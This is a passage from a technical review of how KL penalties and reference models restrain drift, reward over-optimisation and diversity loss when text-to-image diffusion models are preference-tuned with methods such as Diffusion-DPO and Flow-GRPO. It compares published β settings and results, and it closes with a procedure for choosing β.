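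The loss also doesn't measure drift directly. If the denoising errors on the preferred and rejected images rise by the same amount, the margin and the loss stay the same, however large the rise. The loss is computed only on images in the dataset, which excludes those the tuned model now generates. Developers who want to know how far the model has moved must therefore measure it separately. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2026) does this by checking how much the denoising error on preferred images has risen above the pretrained model's. This takes little compute, but it amounts to tracking Δ^w, so it can also miss drift on other images.

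### Why β is in the thousands

Penalty weights in reinforcement learning, including GRPO, are usually well below 1. In DPO for diffusion models, Wang and colleagues set the corresponding weight, β, to 500 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 800 for SDXL, a larger model in the same family, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses 5,000 for both. Most of this gap comes from a difference in units, so the larger values don't mean that the anchor is thousands of times stronger.

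In reinforcement learning, β multiplies a log-ratio of probabilities, but here it multiplies a difference in squared errors. Papers usually report a β that already includes the number of denoising steps in training, T = 1,000. The errors also seem to be averages over all the numbers in the latent image, because Kang and colleagues plot errors below 1, whereas the squared length of a noise vector with 16,384 entries is about 16,384.

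For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 5,000 can be roughly converted to a weight on the KL divergence. Dividing it by 16,384 gives 0.31 per unit of summed squared error, and dividing that by the 1,000 steps gives about 0.0003. Halfway through the model's noise schedule, one unit of squared error in the predicted noise corresponds to about 0.0033 units of log-probability, so the weight is 0.0003/0.0033, or roughly 0.1. Some papers halve the squared errors, which would halve this figure, and the figure also changes with the noise level.

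*SEE-DPO* (Shekhar, Singh and Zhang, 2024) lists a β of 4 for Diffusion-DPO, but its loss multiplies β by T, which gives 4,000. It uses 0.01 for D3PO, a related method that works with the step probabilities directly. The paper attributes the gap to the factor T, but that factor alone would call for a smaller β. The change from log-probabilities to errors is a better explanation.

β determines how large a margin is needed to reduce a pair's weight by a given amount. At β = 2,500, a margin of 0.001 makes the sigmoid's argument 2.5, and the pair's weight falls to 15% of its starting value. At β = 5,000, a margin of 0.0005 has the same effect.

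But β also multiplies the gradient, so increasing it tightens the anchor and enlarges the updates. Li and colleagues blame this for the field's tiny learning rates, around 10⁻⁸. It can't be the whole reason, because AdamW, the optimiser that Wang and colleagues and others use, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels any constant factor. A large β also makes the weight change abruptly from pair to pair, and this may matter more.

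The learning rate can affect drift more than β does. When Kang and colleagues cut β from 5,000 to 1,000 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward fell from 0.32 to 0.23. When they raised the learning rate from 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁸, the model collapsed and ImageReward fell to −0.39. Very low β can also do harm, and *SIPO* (2025) reports that it lowered the same model's score far below its untuned level. But lowering β doesn't always let the model move away from its reference. In *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (2024), no β from 50 to 2,500 could make SDXL draw cartoons when the prompt asked for a photograph.

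### A wider margin with a worse winner

The loss depends on how much the model has changed from the base model on the preferred image compared with the rejected one, so it can fall even while the model gets worse on the preferred image. In this invented example, β is 20 to keep the numbers readable.

| | Change in winner's error | Change in loser's error | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
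| Case A | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.07 | 0.220 |
| Case B | +0.01 | +0.09 | 0.08 | 0.184 |

In case A, the tuned model has become better at denoising the winner and worse at denoising the loser, as intended. In case B, it has become worse at both, but the loss is lower, so training pushes the model towards case B.

Case B is also easier to reach. Part of the added noise is unpredictable, so the winner's error can only fall so far, and a pretrained model may already be near that limit, whereas the loser's error can grow indefinitely. The two images also usually have a lot in common because they share a prompt, so a change to the weights that increases the loser's error tends to increase the winner's too.

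In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 2,000 steps on pairs from the Pick-a-Pic dataset. The margin between winners and losers widened throughout, but the errors on both tended to rise, and sample images became over-saturated and distorted. In a longer run, PickScore and HPS v2 rose early and then levelled off or fell.

Language models have the same weakness. The loss keeps falling while the preferred answers become less probable, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. The paper notes that this is not necessarily a problem. A model can lose probability on one preferred picture and gain it on others that are just as good, so a rising error on winners is a warning sign but doesn't prove damage.

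### Scaling back the loser's gradient

The remedy from Fu and colleagues is to weaken the push away from the loser whenever it would harm the winner. Let G^w and G^l be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the weights, and multiply the loser's gradient by a factor λ. A small step of size η then changes the winner's error by about

$$-\eta\big(\|G^w\|^2-\lambda\,G^w\!\cdot G^l\big)$$

If the two gradients are perpendicular or point in opposing directions, the winner's error cannot rise, and λ can stay at 1. Otherwise, λ must not exceed ‖G^w‖²/(G^w·G^l). For example, if G^w = (1, 0) and G^l = (2, 1), the limit is 1/2. Ordinary DPO, with λ = 1, would raise the winner's error by η, while λ = 0.4 would lower it by 0.2η.

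Computing this limit exactly made each training step about 72% slower. Fu and colleagues therefore replace the gradients with the errors in the network's output, which training already computes:

$$\lambda=(1-\mu)\,\frac{\|\delta^w\|^2}{\delta^w\!\cdot\delta^l},\qquad \delta=\varepsilon_\theta-\varepsilon$$

They cap the result at 1. The constant μ is a safety margin, set to 0.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.6 for SDXL. This version adds almost no time and scored nearly the same, but the guarantee no longer strictly holds. The reference is not used to compute λ, so the safeguard protects the winner but does not measure drift any better than before.

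The table shows ImageReward, which was not part of the training signal. The column "winners only" is ordinary supervised training on the preferred images.

| Base model | Untuned | Winners only | DPO | DPO with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.05 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| SDXL | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.99 | – | −0.78 | 1.11 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguarded method did much better than plain DPO by this score, but training only on the preferred images did slightly better still. With μ = 0.9, the safeguarded method already largely ignores the rejected images. On SDXL, training only on the preferred images made the model worse, probably because SDXL's own images were already better than many of them. The rejected images provide useful information there, and the safeguard adds little to plain DPO.

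The most dramatic result is for FLUX, which Fu and colleagues trained on 186,000 pairs of their own with β = 1,000. Plain DPO cut the model's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.23, while the safeguarded version raised it to 0.71. However, the learning rate was 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the rate for Stable Diffusion 1.5. At 10⁻⁷, plain DPO left FLUX almost unchanged. They report no run between these two rates, where plain DPO might have done reasonably well.

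All these results come from automatic scores, not human raters. Wang and colleagues, who propose a competing method, later compared the two on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and also found that the safeguard helped. ImageReward rose from 0.34 to 0.39 on the HPS v2 prompts and from 0.38 to 0.59 on the Pick-a-Pic prompts.

### Using the reference to weight the errors

Wang and colleagues also tracked how the overall range of images changed during training. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs and is lower when the two are closer. They compared 50,000 generated images with the COCO collection. On both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, FID rose during training with both plain DPO and the safeguarded version. Plain DPO also lost diversity as training went on. A rise in FID isn't necessarily damage, because people may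 prefer images that look less like ordinary photographs, but it shows that the model can still drift when the winner's error is protected.

Their explanation is that DPO treats all errors of the same size alike. Some changes to a half-finished image give another plausible image, such as a different pose, while others give something no photograph resembles. The base model's predictions react much more sharply to the second sort of change. Their method, APO, therefore replaces the squared error ‖δ‖² with

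$$\|\delta\|^2+\lambda\,\|J^{\top}\delta\|^2$$

where J describes how the reference's prediction responds to small changes in its input, and λ is now a fixed strength. With λ = 0.8, an error in a direction where the response is threefold counts 1 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2 times as much as it would in plain DPO. Estimating the extra term takes one more pass through the reference for each image, with a slightly perturbed input.

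With APO, FID on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from around 20 to 16.65. Wang and colleagues also had 40 participants each judge 50 sets of images from untuned SDXL, plain DPO and APO, in shuffled order. The participants preferred APO's images in 78% of comparisons for realism and 76% for aesthetic quality.

### When the rejected images become more likely

The margin can also widen when both errors fall. If the winner's error falls by 0.09 and the loser's by 0.01, the margin is 0.08 and the loss is the same as in case B, but the model has become better at producing both images, including the one people rejected.

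In *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks* (ICCV 2025), Wu, Huang and colleagues report this pattern in D3PO, which, unlike Diffusion-DPO, generates its own pairs during training and uses a reward to pick the winning image. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the log-ratio log(p_θ/p_ref) for the losing images kept rising, whether the reward was the aesthetic score, ImageReward or how well the image file compresses. Wu and colleagues worry that the tuned model becomes more likely to produce distorted or violent pictures.

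Some of that rise is unavoidable because both images come from the model being trained, and the average of log(p_θ/p_ref) over a model's own outputs is its KL divergence from the reference. This average starts at zero and grows as the model drifts, so the losers' curve may partly reflect general drift rather than a particular shift toward bad images. That would also explain why Fu and colleagues, whose pairs came from a fixed dataset, saw the opposite trend.

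Wu and colleagues add a penalty that applies only when the tuned model makes the loser more likely than the reference does. This gives the reference a more direct role than in plain DPO, because a joint rise in both probabilities now has a cost. (The formula as printed appears to have the wrong sign and would reward such a rise, so anyone implementing it should check.) They tested the penalty on three methods, using prompts that name common animals:

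| Method | Aesthetic score, without penalty | With penalty | ImageReward, without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3PO | 6.46 | 7.33 | 0.95 | 1.14 |
| SPO | 5.89 | 6.54 | 0.95 | 1.21 |
| TailorPO | 6.66 | 7.51 | 1.20 | 1.44 |

SPO and TailorPO differ from D3PO mainly in how they decide which half-finished image is better. The untuned model scored 5.79 and 0.65 on the two metrics. These numbers are weak evidence for an anchor, because each metric also served as the training reward.

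Wu and colleagues' transfer test is more informative. They trained on the animal prompts and then tested on general prompts from Pick-a-Pic. D3PO and SPO had aesthetic scores of 5.20 and 5.17, slightly below the untuned model's 5.28, while the full method reached 5.77. In runs three times as long as usual, D3PO and SPO collapsed but the full method did not. The full method also changes how it ranks half-finished images, though, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. A very large penalty also caused a collapse. When they repeated the main comparison on SDXL, their method had the best aesthetic score, but D3PO had a higher ImageReward score (1.90 against 1.85). They used no human raters and did not measure diversity.

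### Adding an entropy term

Shekhar and colleagues think the trouble lies partly in the reference itself. In their view the pretrained model's images are not varied enough, so a model anchored to it has little variety to preserve. They add a term that rewards entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's outputs are, with weight γ relative to the KL penalty. The best model then becomes

$$p(x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/(1+\gamma)}\;e^{r(x)/(\beta(1+\gamma))}$$

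The exponent flattens the reference distribution. With γ = 3, an image that the reference makes 10,000 times less often than another counts as only ten times rarer. This gives both good but unusual images and artefacts a better chance. In the earlier example with plain images, glossy images and artefacts, γ = 3 would raise the artefacts' share from 3% to 21% at β = 0.5, but lower it from 99% to 68% at β = 0.2.

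The algorithm does not quite follow from this argument. Shekhar and colleagues apply the entropy term to the denoising steps, whose spread the noise schedule fixes. Their entropy is therefore the same whatever the weights are, and adding a constant to the objective cannot change which model is best. Any benefit has to come from the altered loss, in which the margin becomes

$$(1+\gamma)\,(e^l_\theta-e^w_\theta)-(e^l_{\text{ref}}-e^w_{\text{ref}})$$

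With γ = 3, the tuned model's errors count four times as much as the reference's, so the reference is a weaker baseline. In plain DPO, subtracting the reference's errors also cancels differences in how hard pictures are to denoise. Here some of those differences remain, and the pairs that get the most weight at the start are those where the base model denoises the winner worse than the loser.

Shekhar and colleagues tested the change only on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 500 prompts. They measured diversity with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares images generated from the same prompt pixel by pixel. Lower values mean more varied images. The untuned model scored 0.210.

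| Method | ImageReward, plain | With entropy term | SSIM, plain | With entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.139 | 0.333 | 0.241 | 0.206 |
| D3PO | −0.209 | −0.003 | 0.419 | 0.318 |
| SPO | 0.191 | 0.585 | 0.167 | 0.158 |

Both measures improved for all three methods, and for Diffusion-DPO the similarity returned to about the base model's level. However, pixel comparisons are a crude test of variety because clutter and noise also lower the similarity. D3PO's aesthetic score fell from 5.05 to 4.85 with the entropy term.

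Plain D3PO also showed clear over-optimisation, with the reward rising as the images became repetitive and noisy. Shekhar and colleagues did not see this with Diffusion-DPO, and they suggest that its much larger dataset of over 800,000 images protected it. Another difference is that Diffusion-DPO used human choices, while D3PO used PickScore to pick the winners among its own images, so it could learn what PickScore overrates.

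Ten people compared the results on 300 prompts. They rated the versions with the entropy term at least 6% higher for diversity and found them more appealing, but saw hardly any improvement in how well the images matched the prompts.

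## How strong should the anchor be?

An anchor that is too weak lets the model exploit the reward's mistakes, and one that is too strong keeps tuning from changing much. Only experiments can show where the useful range lies, and most of the available ones tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO or a close variant.

### Three tasks with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues tuned the model separately on three tasks: arranging objects to match GenEval prompts, writing requested text on a sign, and raising PickScore. They set β to 0.04 for the first two tasks and 0.01 for PickScore, kept the other training settings the same, and repeated each run without the penalty. To look for damage, they scored images made from DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts unrelated to the training tasks.

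| Training task | KL penalty | Task score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| Objects (base 0.63) | no | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| Objects | yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text (base 0.59) | no | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
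| Text | yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore (base 21.72) | no | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

On the object task, the runs with and without the penalty both ended with a reward of 0.95. Without the penalty, every held-out score fell below the base model's. DeQA, which rates visible damage, dropped from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and to 4.01 with it. Text rendering followed the same pattern with smaller drops, though there the penalty lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

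The penalty did not prevent all harm. The aesthetic score ended slightly below the base model's on both tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking still occurs on some prompts. DeQA was no better than chance at spotting deformed objects in Hong and colleagues' test, so a score of 4.01 does not prove that the objects kept their shape.

Training on PickScore gave a different result. Image quality held up without the penalty, and the aesthetic score was higher than with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the held-out scores overlap with PickScore, in which case they may miss the same flaws. But without the penalty, the images converged on a single style and different seeds gave nearly the same picture, while the run with the penalty kept its variety. Liu and colleagues show this collapse only in sample images and report no measure of diversity.

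In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) tuned the same base model without a penalty and measured diversity with OneIG-Bench, a general benchmark for image generators. Diversity fell under every reward they tried, fastest with PickScore and slowest when a vision-language model judged whether the image matched the prompt.

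Whether the penalty prevents the collapse is less certain. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, it recovered less than a tenth of the DreamSim distance that tuning on PickScore had removed. The penalty might work better with rule-based rewards, which score all correct images alike, so the anchor determines their relative probabilities. PickScore almost never gives two images the same score, so small differences in reward can outweigh a weak anchor.

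### An outside test of the released models

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, tested the object models that the Flow-GRPO team released, one trained with the penalty and one without. They generated 32 images for each of the 553 official GenEval prompts and counted an image as correct only if it had exactly the requested number of each object. Under this stricter rule, the base model scored 0.51, the model with the penalty 0.91 and the model without it 0.92.

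These averages are nearly equal, but the results differ on individual prompts. The success rate fell by more than 10 percentage points on ten prompts for the model trained without the penalty, and on only one for the model trained with it. For "a white sandwich", the base model succeeded 28% of the time, the model with the penalty 84% and the model without it 3%. The model without the penalty also put the same pale background in every image and produced nearly identical compositions from different seeds.

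The anchor also preserved how the base model interprets a prompt, even when the detector counts the result as an error. The base model draws "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which the detector labels a teddy bear and marks wrong. The model tuned with the penalty still drew the toy and failed, while the one tuned without it drew an animal and passed every time. It is debatable whether the toy or the animal is the better interpretation.

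Zhang and Liu also measured diversity in the model trained with the penalty. Over 200 prompts, the average distance between eight images of the same prompt fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24. For prompts about spatial relations, it fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Part of this drop is desirable, because failed images vary more than correct ones, but Liu and colleagues' statement that diversity hardly suffered seems too optimistic for prompts like those used in training.

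### Does the anchor cost reward?

The Flow-GRPO results suggest that the anchor barely reduces reward, but *GARDO* reports a large reduction. *GARDO* mainly proposes its own method, but its baselines include ordinary GRPO on the same base model, with and without a penalty. Each task had a fixed number of training steps. In the table, "scaling" means GRPO's usual division of rewards by the group's standard deviation, and diversity is the average distance between embeddings of images made from the same DrawBench prompt.

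| Training task | β | Scaling | Task score | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | – | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Objects, 2,000 steps (base 0.63) | 0 | yes | 0.95 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Objects, 2,000 steps | 0 | no | 0.94 | 0.79 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Objects, 2,000 steps | 0.01 | no | 0.81 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| Text, 600 steps (base 0.58) | 0 | yes | 0.93 | 0.61 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
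| Text, 600 steps | 0 | no | 0.92 | 0.68 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Text, 600 steps | 0.01 | no | 0.86 | 0.90 | 9.89 | 21.32 |

Turning off the scaling helped a little. Adding the penalty helped far more, raising HPSv3 above the base model's level and restoring nearly all the diversity, but it lowered scores by 13 percentage points on the object task and 6 on text.

Liu and colleagues trained the runs with the penalty for longer, until their reward caught up, whereas *GARDO* stopped all runs at the same step. A run that learns more slowly will look worse in *GARDO*'s comparison even if it would eventually reach the same score.

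*GARDO* includes one test of this, using DiffusionNFT, the method that adjusts the velocity directly:

| β | Steps | GenEval | Aesthetic | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.63 | 5.07 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| 0 | 400 | 0.94 | 4.23 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| 0.04 | 400 | 0.72 | 4.87 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| 0.04 | 1,200 | 0.90 | 4.55 | 10.04 | 13.70 |

Tripling the training narrowed the gap in reward from 22 percentage points to 4, but HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04 and the aesthetic score also fell. HPSv3 remained above the base model's level and far above the run without a penalty. Diversity was low in all three tuned models, so with this method the penalty protected quality much better than diversity.

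#### What the theory predicts

The formula for the best model under the penalty also suggests that the missing reward is mostly a matter of time. Suppose that a correct image earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that the base model is correct with probability q. Bhatnagar shows that the best model's odds of a correct image are then

$$e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

For the object task, raising the score from 0.63 to 0.81 multiplies the odds by 2.5. If all prompts were equally hard, 0.81 would be the best possible score only at β = 1/ln 2.5, or about 1.1. If wrong images received half marks, β would be about 0.5. The run used β = 0.01, so it probably stopped far short of its optimum. This assumes the code treats the penalty and the log-probabilities alike, either summing or averaging both over the latent image.

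Bhatnagar uses the same formula to show that the best model can make no image more than e^(1/β) times as likely as the base model does. At β = 0.04 that limit is e²⁵, or about 72 billion, so a penalty this weak rules out almost nothing. Anchors of this strength probably help by slowing drift and opposing changes that earn no reward, rather than by keeping the eventual optimum close to the base model. That would explain why the held-out scores in the DiffusionNFT run kept falling during training.

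Scaling also complicates the comparison because it effectively multiplies the penalty by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If half the images in a group score 1 and half score 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.25, so Liu and colleagues' β of 0.04 is equivalent to 0.01 without scaling. The two teams' steps may also differ in size, since Liu and colleagues trained on 24 GPUs and the *GARDO* team on 8.

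The penalty may slow learning most near the end of training. Once all the images in a group earn the maximum reward, the reward no longer pushes the model, but the penalty still pulls it back towards the base model. Progress then depends on the prompts where some images still fail.

#### Skills that the base model lacks

*GARDO* also argues that an anchor can prevent a model from learning what the base model cannot do. It tests this by tuning each model for 2,000 steps on prompts asking for one to nine objects, then testing it on prompts asking for ten and eleven, where the base model almost always fails.

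| β | Accuracy, 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The strongest anchor, β = 0.04, held the model back on unfamiliar numbers. This may again reflect slow learning, because that model had gained only 13 points even on the numbers in its training set. At β = 0.01, the model did as well as the unanchored one on ten and eleven objects, despite scoring 21 points lower on the numbers it had trained on. The extra accuracy from removing the anchor evidently did not carry over to larger numbers. The comparison covers only accuracy and does not measure what the unanchored model lost in quality or diversity.

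Zhang and Liu's results with the penalty show that an anchor need not block new skills. The base model failed all 32 attempts on each of 31 of the 100 prompts about spatial relations, but the model tuned with β at 0.04 got those prompts right 93% of the time. The base model could already get most of them right, though rarely. When Zhang and Liu drew 128 images from it for each prompt, 20 of the 31 prompts succeeded at least once.

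### Is the penalty just another way of stopping early?

Liu and colleagues say that training with the penalty is not equivalent in practice to training without it and stopping sooner. They base this on learning curves for the three tasks, in which the runs with the penalty start more slowly but reach a similar reward with better image quality. If the penalty mainly slowed training, stopping sooner without it might give the same result with less compute.

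The final scores support this claim but don't settle it. The DeQA score of 2.77 is from the end of the unpenalised run, and an earlier checkpoint might have had nearly the same GenEval score with less damage. The fairest comparison would match each penalised run with the checkpoint from the unpenalised run that reached the same reward, then compare held-out scores and human ratings.

The *GARDO* figures allow a rough version of this comparison if we assume that, in each run without a penalty, every held-out score changed linearly as GenEval rose. The table compares the resulting estimates with the actual scores from runs with a penalty.

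| Method and GenEval score | HPSv3, stopped early (estimate) | HPSv3, with penalty | Diversity, stopped early (estimate) | Diversity, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without scaling, 0.81 | 8.1 | 10.17 | 18.4 | 21.73 |
| DiffusionNFT, 0.90 | 6.2 | 10.04 | 13.1 | 13.70 |

The penalty looks clearly better than stopping early on HPSv3 with both methods. On diversity, it looks better with GRPO but hardly different with DiffusionNFT. The straight line is a guess. If most of the damage came late in training, stopping early would do better than estimated here.

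There is also good reason to expect a KL penalty and early stopping to have different effects. McAllister and colleagues point out that Flow-GRPO learns from random perturbations at every denoising step, so only a small part of each update raises the reward. The rest moves the model in directions that the reward does not measure. In their runs without a penalty, the images drifted in style on every prompt they tried. A KL penalty opposes all drift, but changes that raise the reward can offset the penalty, whereas stopping early limits useful and useless changes alike.

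In long runs, image quality can also depend on when training happens to stop. McAllister and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO eventually produced grid-like artefacts that came and went during training and were severe at epoch 830. They infer that the reward penalised the grid only weakly. A developer choosing a checkpoint by reward alone could easily pick one that produces these artefacts.

Stopping early can also miss skills that improve only late in training. Zhang and Liu trained their own models on spatial relations with β = 0.04 and tested them on objects that had appeared in training. The success rate rose only from 17% to 24% over the first 26,000 images, but reached 53% after 78,000. It then stayed almost flat up to 95,000 images. This was one training run, and every version of it had the penalty.

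In language models, by contrast, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty gave no more true reward than stopping early. One possible reason for the difference is that the language reward was meant to measure overall quality, while an object detector ignores most of what makes an image good. An anchor has more to preserve when the reward measures fewer aspects of quality. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

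A penalty can be combined with early stopping. In the DiffusionNFT runs, the checkpoint with the best held-out scores was trained with a penalty for only 400 steps. A developer who needed high GenEval accuracy would have to use the later checkpoint and accept its lower held-out scores.

### Prompt fidelity and an earlier sweep of β

An anchor matters most for prompt fidelity when the reward does not take the prompt as input. *PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this case with the aesthetic score on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a much older model. Its method trains the model to predict the difference in reward between two images from the same prompt. For each image, it computes the log of the ratio of the image's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the base model. It then trains the model to bring the difference between the two log-ratios towards the difference in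 reward divided by β, the weight of the KL penalty. If the two match exactly, the model maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty on the whole denoising path.

Training ran for 250 epochs on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The baseline was DDPO, an early policy-gradient method, run without a KL penalty. HPSv2 and PickScore, which take the prompt into account, served as held-out scores.

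- DDPO ended up ignoring the prompts and made similar images for every animal.
- *PRDP* with β = 0.1 failed in the same way, with an even higher aesthetic score.
- As β increased, HPSv2 and PickScore recovered.
- At β = 10, the images were much more attractive than the base model's and still showed the right animals.

The comparison with DDPO changes the algorithm as well as the penalty, so it cannot isolate the penalty's effect. The sweep within *PRDP* does not have that problem, and shows that a KL term gives no protection if β is too small. All the test prompts had appeared in training, so the sweep does not show how well prompt fidelity is preserved on new prompts.

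For HPSv2 and PickScore as training rewards, the same team used a β of 3 × 10⁻⁵ or 3 × 10⁻⁶. Part of the gap between these values and the β for the aesthetic score comes from the rewards' different scales. Tuning raised HPSv2 by about 0.06, while aesthetic scores can rise by a point or more, so the same β restrains the aesthetic score much less. That explains a factor of perhaps 20 or 30, but the β values differ by a factor of more than 300,000. Most of the gap therefore reflects a stronger anchor for the aesthetic score, which makes sense because that score doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt.

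The newer experiments show a milder form of the same problem. In the *GARDO* runs trained only on text rendering, accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether the model draws the right objects, fell from 0.63 to 0.52 with ordinary GRPO and no penalty. Without scaling, it fell to 0.57, and adding the penalty with β = 0.01 brought it to 0.64.

### Published settings

| Source | Training reward | β |
|---|---|---|
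| Liu and colleagues | Object and text rules | 0.04 |
| Liu and colleagues | PickScore | 0.01 |
| Zhang and Liu | Object rules, groups of 8 images | 0.04 |
| *GARDO*, plain GRPO without scaling | Object and text rules | 0.01 |
| Deng and colleagues | Aesthetic score | 10 |
| Deng and colleagues | HPSv2 or PickScore | 3 × 10⁻⁵ or 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

Researchers often start with a β from earlier work. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026) takes its penalty and its β of 0.04 from Flow-GRPO, although its reward is the image model's own confidence rather than an outside score. In some training settings, confidence rose quickly and the images then became degenerate. One such setting generated the training images without classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the prompt's influence. A standard β may therefore not prevent degenerate images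 when the reward or the sampler changes.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) sets β to 0.01 for generating images and 0.02 for editing them, with a reward from a frozen judge that applies written criteria. The paper's reason for the higher value is that editing leaves the model fewer choices and makes its outputs more likely to collapse. This is plausible, because an edit should keep most of the original picture, but the argument alone does not show that doubling β is the right adjustment.

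The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Ovis Team anchored a released 7-billion-parameter model designed for rendering text. After supervised training, the team applied DPO with the supervised model as the frozen reference, using a "large" β and large batches to limit drift from that reference. It then ran GRPO for about 500 steps on text-rendering prompts, with a KL penalty towards the DPO model. The report doesn't give the value of β for either stage.

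The choice of reference in that pipeline matters as much as the missing numbers. Each stage is anchored to the model from the previous stage, so small departures can add up. A developer following the same recipe should also compare the final model with the supervised one, because KL divergence can be low in the last stage even if the model drifted during DPO.

### Choosing β

No published value is safe to copy without testing, because a value's effect depends on the reward, the scaling, the noise schedule and the code. The experiments above suggest the following procedure.

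1. Fix the training code and sampler first. Check whether the code sums or averages the penalty, and whether it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. Changing any of these later changes what β means.
2. Choose the held-out checks before training. They should include a quality score unlike the reward, a test of prompt fidelity, and a diversity measure with several seeds per prompt. Use general prompts as well as prompts like those in training, since each can reveal damage that the other misses.
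3. Train at β = 0 and at several values spaced by a factor of about three, such as 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for GRPO. The run at zero shows what the reward encourages when nothing restrains it. If results change sharply between two neighbouring values, add one between them.
4. Save checkpoints often, and plot each held-out score against the reward instead of against training steps. This separates a run that is merely slow from one that pays more in quality for the same reward. If a run with a good curve has not levelled off, train it for longer before rejecting its β.
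5. Record the KL divergence itself, before multiplying it by β. Liu and colleagues tuned β so that the divergence stayed small and nearly constant during training. If it keeps rising while the reward is flat, the model is drifting for no benefit. If both barely move, the anchor may be too strong.
6. Generate images from the same prompts and seeds with the base model and each candidate, and look at them side by side. Look for a shared background or style, repeated compositions and deformed objects. Check the prompts with the largest losses individually, because an average can hide a case like the white sandwich.
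7. Confirm the choice with human ratings and at least one score that played no part in selecting β. Choosing the best of many checkpoints on a held-out score also exploits that score's errors, though more weakly than training on it.

Suppose a developer requires HPSv3 to stay at or above the base model's level and diversity to stay within 5% of it. Of the three *GARDO* object runs, only the one at β = 0.01 meets both requirements, with a GenEval score of 0.81. The developer would next continue that run to see how far GenEval rises before the run violates either requirement, and only then try a weaker anchor.

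Sweeping the anchor strength takes a lot of compute but is feasible. *GARDO* reports about 49 seconds per training step on eight A800 GPUs, so a 2,000-step run takes about 27 hours and five such runs take under six days. Shorter runs can rule out values at which the images quickly degrade. They are less useful for ruling out strong anchors, because strongly anchored runs learn slowly and some skills appear only after tens of thousands of images.

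## Should the reference stay frozen, be updated or be dropped?

A developer can keep the reference frozen, replace it with newer versions of the tuned model during training, or train without a reference.

### What a frozen reference costs

*GARDO* makes two arguments against a frozen reference. First, the KL divergence grows as the tuned model improves, so the penalty makes up a growing share of the loss until the model hardly learns. Second, the base model is what the developer wants to improve on, so it is a poor guide to good images.

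A growing penalty isn't necessarily a fault. At the optimum, the pull towards reward and the pull towards the base model cancel exactly, so a penalty that stops learning may be working as intended. It is a problem only if the model still has useful changes to make. The Flow-GRPO results also showed that a model can reach a high reward with a frozen reference, though it takes more training.

In DPO, a fixed reference has a different drawback. Each update shrinks as the margin over the reference widens, so the model eventually learns little from further training. Kang and colleagues found that ordinary Diffusion-DPO stays close to the pretrained model and changes its images only subtly.

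Estimates of log-probability ratios based on denoising errors also become noisier as the tuned model moves away from the reference, according to Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*.

### How small steps add up

Zhu and colleagues also give the clearest argument for keeping a frozen anchor. Suppose training runs in rounds, each round reaches the best model under the KL penalty, and that model becomes the next round's reference. Every round multiplies an image's probability by exp(r/β), so after K rounds

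$$p_K(x)\propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{K r(x)/\beta}$$

Updating the reference after each of K rounds at β gives the same model as a frozen reference at β/K. For example, ten rounds at β = 1 give the same model as a single round at β = 0.1.

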